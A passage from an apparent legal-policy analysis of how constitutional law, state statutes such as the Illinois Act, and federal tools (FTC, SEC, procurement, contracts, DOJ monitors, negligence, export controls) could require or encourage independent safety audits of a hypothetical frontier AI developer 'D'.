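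The audit report that Illinois will require D to publish may criticize D. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and the result often depends on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
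- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech under *Central Hudson* (1980). The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** is the most lenient. It allows a state to require factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome.

In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that fact. It limited this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where California had required clinics that opposed abortion to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover the notices, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

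In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar content. It held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the same court also blocked required reports on online risks to children, because the reports made businesses give opinions about what was harmful. It has even rejected cancer warnings where scientists disagreed about the risk.

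D could use these rulings against an audit report. Experts disagree about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and an auditor has to judge, for example, whether D's compliance staff have real authority. D would argue that Illinois is forcing it to publish one side of a scientific dispute.

The state's best reply is that the report concerns D's own product and compares D's conduct with a framework D wrote. The panel in *X Corp.* suggested that a law could require a company to disclose its existing policies. Buyers can use the information to choose between models, and D remains free to publish a rebuttal. The Ninth Circuit has also upheld a warning about cell phone radiation despite disagreement over the danger. A case against the Illinois Act would probably go to the Seventh Circuit, which does not have to follow these rulings.

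In the current test case, xAI asked a court to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He was inclined to regard them as factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, so he used the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction.

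xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California argued there that the law requires "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, supported a relaxed test in a July brief, described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

A dispute over climate reporting is a closer parallel to a dispute over audits. California's SB 261 requires companies to describe the financial risks they face from climate change. The Ninth Circuit blocked it in November 2025 while an appeal continued (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025). It did not block a companion law that requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. At a hearing in January 2026, the judges explored the line between standardized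 factual data and a narrative that requires judgment (FBT Gibbons, *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, 2026).

An audit report contains both facts and judgments. For example, it might state the fact that D skipped four of its 50 planned tests and the judgment that D's safeguards are inadequate. A careful legislature would separate the two and make clear that the judgments are the auditor's. It could also have the state publish the report, so that D would not have to repeat criticism it disputes. If a court struck down only the duty to publish, D would still have to undergo the audit, but its customers might never learn the result.

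### Access to D's records

D might also object that compulsory access is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. That amendment restricts the government, so D would first have to show that a private auditor it hired was acting for the state. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), where federal rules required railroads to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, but it upheld the tests.

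The main precedent for D would be *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. Operators who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck the rule down 5–4 because operators could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The city could have used a subpoena, which a hotel can contest before complying, and an officer could have guarded the records in the meantime.

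Illinois can answer that its system is much gentler. D chooses the auditor and negotiates the security rules, the auditor may see only what is reasonably necessary, and D pays nothing until the attorney general has persuaded a judge. D's best response is that the judge would be punishing it for a refusal it had already made, whereas *Patel* calls for review before D risks a penalty. A statute could remove the doubt by letting D ask a judge to narrow a demand, without penalizing D for waiting for the ruling.

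The state could also invoke the exception for closely regulated industries, but this argument is weaker. In *Patel*, the Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Frontier AI may be at least as dangerous as the last of these, but governments have barely begun to regulate it. For unannounced inspections like those in AAL-4, officials could ask a judge for a warrant without telling D.

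According to Simpson (2026), xAI brought Fifth Amendment claims as well as free-speech claims against AB 2013 in *xAI v. Bonta*. D might similarly argue that publishing its trade secrets would take its property without compensation. That argument is fairly weak in Illinois, where D can redact them.

### One state's audit, nationwide effect

The Illinois Act applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) interprets this as covering effectively every major frontier developer in the world. D will probably prepare one framework and undergo one audit for its whole business, so in practice Illinois would be setting a rule for customers in Texas and New York as well.

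The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and courts infer that this power limits state laws even when Congress has not acted. This limit, the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly prevents states from favoring their own businesses, but Illinois treats developers alike wherever they are based.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers argued for a broader limit. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small spaces. The state produces almost no pork but accounts for about 13% of national consumption, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or lose a large market. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that such effects in other states make a law almost automatically invalid.

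D could still rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about this test, though six kept it in some form. The pork producers still lost 5–4. Some justices in the majority saw no substantial burden, and some thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against the welfare of pigs.

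A single $1 million audit is a small burden compared with the benefit of preventing mass deaths. If all 50 states required separate audits at that price, the cost would rise to $50 million, or 2.5% of revenue, and D's claim would be more plausible. Crowell & Moring considers the duties in Illinois, California and New York similar enough for a single compliance program.

The Illinois framework must cover internal use, so an auditor might examine a model that D never sells and runs only in a Texas data center. D's best argument is that Illinois would then be regulating conduct entirely outside its borders, which *Ross* did not clearly permit. Illinois would reply that D sells other models in Illinois, and that an internal model that escaped could harm people there.

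In the California climate case, the court dismissed a similar claim about out-of-state effects early, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law*. But the challengers later won a temporary injunction on their speech claim.

### The December 2025 order and its lawsuits

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, to discourage state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order does not cancel those laws. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president cannot create that conflict just by telling federal officials what policy he prefers. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with federal laws on airlines and vehicle emissions, in which Congress itself displaced state rules.

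The order instead relies on litigation and financial pressure. The Justice Department created a task force in January 2026 to sue states over their AI laws. Possible grounds for the suits include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with laws it considers onerous, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

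The order also asks the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override state laws. An agency can override state law only with powers that Congress has given it, and Crowell & Moring doubts that an FCC standard would survive a challenge without clear authority from Congress.

A Colorado case appears to be the first lawsuit since the order in which the federal government has tried to have a state AI law struck down, according to Brenner's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The law required developers to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as hiring and health care. xAI filed the suit on April 9, 2026. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports that xAI raised free speech, out-of-state effects and the *Pike*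 test.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 with a different argument, that the law denied people equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination to promote diversity (CNA, *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*). Colorado had repealed the law by July, so the court may never rule on these arguments (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The equal-protection claim would be of little use against Illinois, whose audit does not concern race or sex.

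In August the department supported xAI in another case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This time it filed only a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party.

No developer or federal agency appears to have sued over the Illinois Act by early December 2026, although the administration strongly opposes such state laws. The audit duty does not begin until 2028, so a judge might consider a challenge premature. Some developers may also not want to sue. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, so D might have to sue without its largest rival's support.

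### Federal ceilings and floors

Congress can override the Illinois Act, but the overriding law must regulate private parties rather than give orders to states. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), when it struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Congress could impose federal audit duties on developers or give them a right to operate free of state audit rules, but it could not simply forbid states to legislate.

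A federal ceiling prevents states from demanding more than the federal law does. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. If federal law required one thorough audit a year, the difference for D would look like this:

| Illinois rule | Under a ceiling | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two thorough audits a year | D needs only the federal audit | D needs both |
| One thorough audit every two years | D needs only the federal audit | D needs only the federal audit |
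| Two brief audits a year | D needs only the federal audit | Unclear, because the Illinois audits are more frequent but less thorough |

The approach in the last row would cause disputes, and a bill could reduce them by naming an official to decide which state rules are stricter. Even if federal law set only a floor, it would prevail over state law where D could not obey both. For example, Illinois might require D to publish a finding that federal law required it to keep secret.

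The June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Critics saw little difference between federalizing these laws and abolishing them. At the December panel Keith covered, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

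The FRONTIER Act as introduced would set a ceiling on audit requirements, while Trahan's November outline describes a floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a ceiling and is drafting his own audit bill with a floor. A ceiling would spare D from following different rules in different states, but it would prevent states from responding if the federal audit proved too weak.

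Congress has had trouble agreeing either to block state AI regulation or to pass a comprehensive federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add a ban to the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). None of the three speakers on the December panel expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

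The timing of an override could matter as much as its scope. If Congress canceled the Illinois duty immediately but the government needed two years to license federal auditors, D would face no compulsory audit in the meantime. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping state duties in force until the first federal audits were due.

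## Enforcing audits without an audit statute

Outside Illinois, no American law specifically requires a frontier developer to have an independent audit. But officials, customers and accident victims can use more general laws to give developers a reason to be audited, or to punish a developer that lied about having an audit. Each law applies only after the developer has done something such as make a promise, sign a contract or injure someone.

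| Route | Who can act, and against whom | Main remedy | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to the public | The FTC, state attorneys general and sometimes consumers, against a company that misled customers | An order, which can include outside audits | Promise nothing specific |
| Statements to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors and investors, against the company and its executives | Damages and penalties | Stay silent or vague |
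| Government purchasing | The agency, against its suppliers | Loss of the contract, and treble damages for false claims | Sell only to private customers |
| Contract | Usually only the other party | Suspension, termination or damages | Find a supplier or customer that doesn't ask |
| Criminal settlement | The Justice Department, against a company suspected of a crime | An independent monitor | Report and fix problems early |
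| Negligence | Injured people, against whoever was careless | Compensation | Show that an audit would have changed nothing |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department, against exporters and data centers | License conditions, fines or prison | Keep chips, models and customers in the United States |

### Promises to the public

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

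1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead people.
2. Those people are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning it is likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy.

Suppose a company signs the White House Accord and a year later has hired no auditor. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the FTC could punish a company that breaks the accord's commitments, because they are public. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

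The Accord's wording makes FTC enforcement harder. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines, so the company could answer that it had stated a goal and still intended to meet it. Most people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot have never read the Accord, and the FTC would struggle to show that it influenced them. A hospital choosing a model for its doctors is more likely to care about it.

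The FTC would have a much easier case if the company's sales brochure falsely stated as fact that independent auditors had checked its models, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The National Law Review notes that the Accord does not require companies to publish audit reports, so customers might not discover the lie themselves. A company could also keep its promise cheaply by paying for a brief evaluation. D did not sign the Accord, so it made no such promise.

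The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main way of recovering customers' money directly in court. Its usual remedy is an order, often lasting 20 years, which can require audits. A company that violates an order faces civil penalties of about $53,000 per violation at the 2025 rate, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. A company that went a year without a required audit could therefore face about $19 million in penalties, more than six times the highest Illinois penalty.

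A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have an outsider assess its privacy program every two years. The assessor approved the program for a period in which Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained its users' data. The assessments had not exposed the problem, but the order gave the FTC a basis for penalizing Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

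### The FTC's inquiry

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi's source said the agency also planned to question senior executives and send demands to other AI organizations. AI Central names METR as one of these organizations, so the inquiry may examine an outside evaluator as well as the developers.

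The subpoenas let the FTC compare a company's internal records with its public safety claims, much as an auditor would. But it is looking for violations of consumer law, not testing models against a safety standard. The FTC had apparently not filed a complaint against either company by early December.

The FTC's recent record suggests that it would rather bring a deception case than argue that releasing an unaudited model is "unfair". An unfairness case requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) recounts that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, objected on that ground in 2024 to penalizing Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The FTC has since set aside its order against Rytr but still pursues false claims about AI products, according to *The Federal Trade Commission's Current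 Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta).

States have similar consumer laws, and many let consumers sue too. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot. A change in federal policy would not end that case.

### Statements to investors

False claims about audits could affect the price people pay for a company's shares. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of its shares. The SEC can sue, and so can investors who relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Investors must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or, in most courts, was reckless about whether it was.

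Suppose D were a listed company worth $10 billion and told shareholders that independent experts audited its models every year. A newspaper then reveals that nobody has audited them, and the shares fall by 8%. If investors who bought at the inflated price held a quarter of the shares, their losses could be around $200 million. D would have less to fear from the SEC alone if the harm were small. In 2025 the agency imposed no fine when it settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company that had exaggerated what its AI ordering system could do without human help.

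D could avoid most of this risk by choosing its words carefully. Courts usually treat a phrase such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead an investor. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. A listed company that never mentions audits therefore faces little risk under this rule, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading. Of the Accord's signatories, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are listed, so this route applies to them directly. The rule also covers private share sales, but those investors are fewer and may have seen the company's internal documents.

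### Government purchasing

The federal government can require audits of its suppliers without regulating everyone else. The Defense Department has tried this on a large scale with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. At Level 2, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements. Contractors certified by an outside assessor must renew the certificate every three years and confirm it yearly, according to Brillient (2026), a company that earned one in November.

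The department planned to introduce the program in four phases. Phase 1 began in November 2025 and relied mostly on contractors assessing themselves. Phase 2, due on November 10, 2026, would have made outside certification a condition of many contracts. Phase 3 would have added government-run assessments for the most sensitive work in 2027, and Phase 4 would have extended the rules to all relevant contracts in 2028.

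On July 13, the department suspended Phase 2 of the CMMC program before it began, after complaints about the burden on small contractors, according to Singsit (2026), *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*. A September 3 memo then told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Self-assessments and the underlying security duties remain.

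One cause of the trouble was a shortage of assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, counts around 100 assessment firms and quotes experts who think the program needs thousands. The department had estimated that about 76,000 companies would eventually need outside certification. With 100 firms and a three-year cycle, each firm would need to do about 250 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day.

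Cost was another problem. The head of SmartCert, a company with five employees, told a House subcommittee that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, fix its systems and pay the assessor. D could pay that easily, so an AI program limited to frontier developers would cause less hardship. It would still need enough auditors, and the CMMC experience suggests finding them before setting a deadline.

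Certification kept some value after the suspension. Most contractors in a Redspin survey had obtained a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward one, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells these assessments, so its respondents may be unusually committed to certification.

A contractor that lies about its compliance also risks a claim under the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its loss plus penalties, and a whistleblower can sue on its behalf for a share of the money. In November 2026 the defense contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims that they had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements and had submitted inaccurate assessments. The government did not point to any data breach, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement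 With Defense Contractors* (2026). An AI developer that falsely certified an audit to win a contract would risk the same liability, and one of its engineers might report it.

A purchasing rule can't compel an audit of a developer that doesn't want government business. If D earned $100 million a year from federal agencies, it would pay $1 million for an audit. But if it expected the audit to expose failings that would cost it $300 million in private sales, it could give up the government contracts instead. An agency that depends on D's model may also be reluctant to lose access to it.

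An AI rule equivalent to CMMC might also leave D's internal models unexamined, because CMMC covers the computer systems that hold the government's information, not the safety of the contractor's products.

### Audit clauses in contracts

A cloud provider or large customer can improve its chances of getting an audit by requiring one in its contract with the developer. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties. A useful clause would name the audit standard, the deadline and who gets the report. It would also let a cloud provider suspend service if the developer failed to deliver.

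That right matters more than a claim for damages. If D skips an audit and nothing goes wrong, the provider has lost almost nothing that a court could measure. The contract can set a payment in advance, but courts refuse to enforce one that is plainly a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A judge could in theory order D to undergo the audit, but American courts prefer to award money and hesitate to supervise complicated work.

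Suppliers can also make their customers impose conditions on others. In November 2026 Nvidia told data-center operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia also began requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, as Lau and colleagues report. An audit clause could spread through the supply chain in the same way, but it would carry the antitrust risks of any private restriction on dealing.

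People outside a contract usually cannot enforce it, even if it was meant to make them safer. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company failed to provide enough water pressure. New York's highest court held that the warehouse's owner could not sue, because the company had made its promise to the city and had not agreed to be liable to every resident. A person injured by D's model would face the same objection if she sued over an audit clause in D's cloud contract. Many commercial contracts expressly rule out such suits by stating that only the parties have rights under them.

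The provider can therefore forgive a missed audit whenever it likes. If D brings the provider $200 million in annual profit, as in the earlier example, the provider has a strong reason to extend the deadline. The parties could give an independent body the right to enforce the clause, but D would have little reason to accept that unless an important customer insisted.

### Monitors and the Justice Department's guidance

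Prosecutors can obtain something like a compulsory audit when they settle a criminal case. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges and later drop them if the company keeps its promises. One promise may be to pay for a monitor, an outside expert who checks the company's reforms and reports to the Justice Department. A judge can also order monitoring as part of a sentence. A monitor can stay for years and see internal records, but the settlement limits which subjects the monitor can examine.

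Prosecutors first need evidence of a crime. Refusing an audit is not a crime, but lying about one to investors or the government can be. Crimes committed by AI agents are harder to prosecute because the main federal hacking statute generally requires someone to act knowingly or intentionally. Zweifel-Keegan suggests that criminal hacking laws may cover less of what autonomous agents do than consumer protection law does.

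On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "SI" (Super Intelligence), the administration's term for AI. The announcement emphasizes limits on automated authority, ongoing monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI compliance guidance places corporate oversight at the center* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department cites the White House Accord in the nine-page memo but states that it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

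Prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms to settle. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources, and whether it works in practice. D could use an audit to help show that its program works in practice. But a report that D's managers had read and ignored would count against D, because it would prove that they knew about the problem. The guidance does not require companies to hire an outside auditor, and a separate team inside the company might count as independent.

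The threat of a monitor has weakened. In 2024 Justice Department officials warned that a company with poor AI controls might have to accept one, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States Department of Justice Announces New Corporate Compliance Directives for AI*. In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division told prosecutors to use monitors more sparingly and limit their cost. Later that year prosecutors dropped their case against Boeing over the 737 MAX under an agreement that let the company hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

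The Justice Department also has a policy, adopted in March 2026, of declining to prosecute companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances (Manatt, *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*). The policy does not cover antitrust crimes. It may encourage some developers to commission audits voluntarily, because they have to find misconduct before they can report it.

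### Negligence

If a developer's model injures someone, the victim can sue the developer for negligence. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Whether the developer had an audit matters mainly for deciding if it took reasonable care.

Industry custom helps a jury decide what counts as reasonable. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might treat the Accord as industry custom, which would affect even developers that never signed it. A victim's lawyer could then ask why D did less than its largest competitors. Courts could take years to establish this custom through individual cases.

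A company also cannot defend itself by showing that the rest of its industry was equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs towing coal barges sailed into a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owner liable, reasoning that radios were cheap and useful and that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. D could therefore lose even if most developers had no outside audits.

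Hand later expressed the idea as a comparison between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a $1 million audit would reduce the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident by one in 1,000. The audit would prevent $2 million of expected harm, twice its cost, so skipping it looks careless. If it reduced the chance by only one in 10,000, it would prevent $200,000 of expected harm, and D could defend skipping it. Nobody can yet estimate these figures reliably, so each side would hire experts with very different estimates.

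Causation is likely to be the victim's biggest difficulty. She would have to show that an audit would probably have found the flaw and that D would have fixed it in time. If the accident involved a capability that no existing test detects, D could argue that an audit would have made no difference. She would have far better evidence if an auditor had reported the flaw six months earlier than if there were no report at all. A developer that doesn't intend to act on an audit's findings therefore has a reason to avoid audits.

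D could use a good audit in its own defense, but the audit would not settle whether D was negligent. California's SB 813 reaches much the same result for audits under its standards. Negligence liability also arises only after someone has suffered harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than D has.

### Export controls and emergency powers

The federal government can already make companies investigate their computing customers, but mainly to keep technology away from foreign adversaries. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The proposal does not appear to have become a binding rule.

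Its main legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. That law would be hard to apply to an American company that trains an unaudited model in Texas for American customers.

A newer rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaches further into the cloud business. The interim final rule took effect on November 19, 2026, while BIS was still inviting comments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad from chips they could not lawfully buy. A company now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau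 or another arms-embargoed country.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers and who owns them. If the data center will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before proceeding. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data center later starts serving a restricted customer.

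This is enforceable customer screening, but it covers only nationality and ownership. A data center could comply fully while renting chips to D, which has its headquarters in the United States, even if D had never tested its models for biological risks or shown anyone a safety report.

The bureau's authority even over foreign customers is open to question. It previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. It also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the bureau now claims its 2023 rules already covered these services. If its power over foreign customers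 is this uncertain, a rule requiring domestic cloud providers to demand safety audits would be much harder to defend.

The government could more easily make an audit a condition of an export license. If D needed permission to send model weights or controlled chips overseas, officials might first require an independent check of its security. D would have few ways to challenge the condition, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The Cato Institute cites export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of a possible "de facto" market ban, and worries about how much discretion such controls give the executive branch. A developer that kept its models and customers in the United States would have much less need for a license.

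The Defense Production Act is the more plausible source of emergency power over domestic developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make companies report large training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act lets the government demand reports and inspect records and premises when necessary to administer the Act, which comes close to an audit by officials. A developer would argue that Congress wrote the law to secure supplies for national defense, not to set safety standards for commercial products. Many of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.
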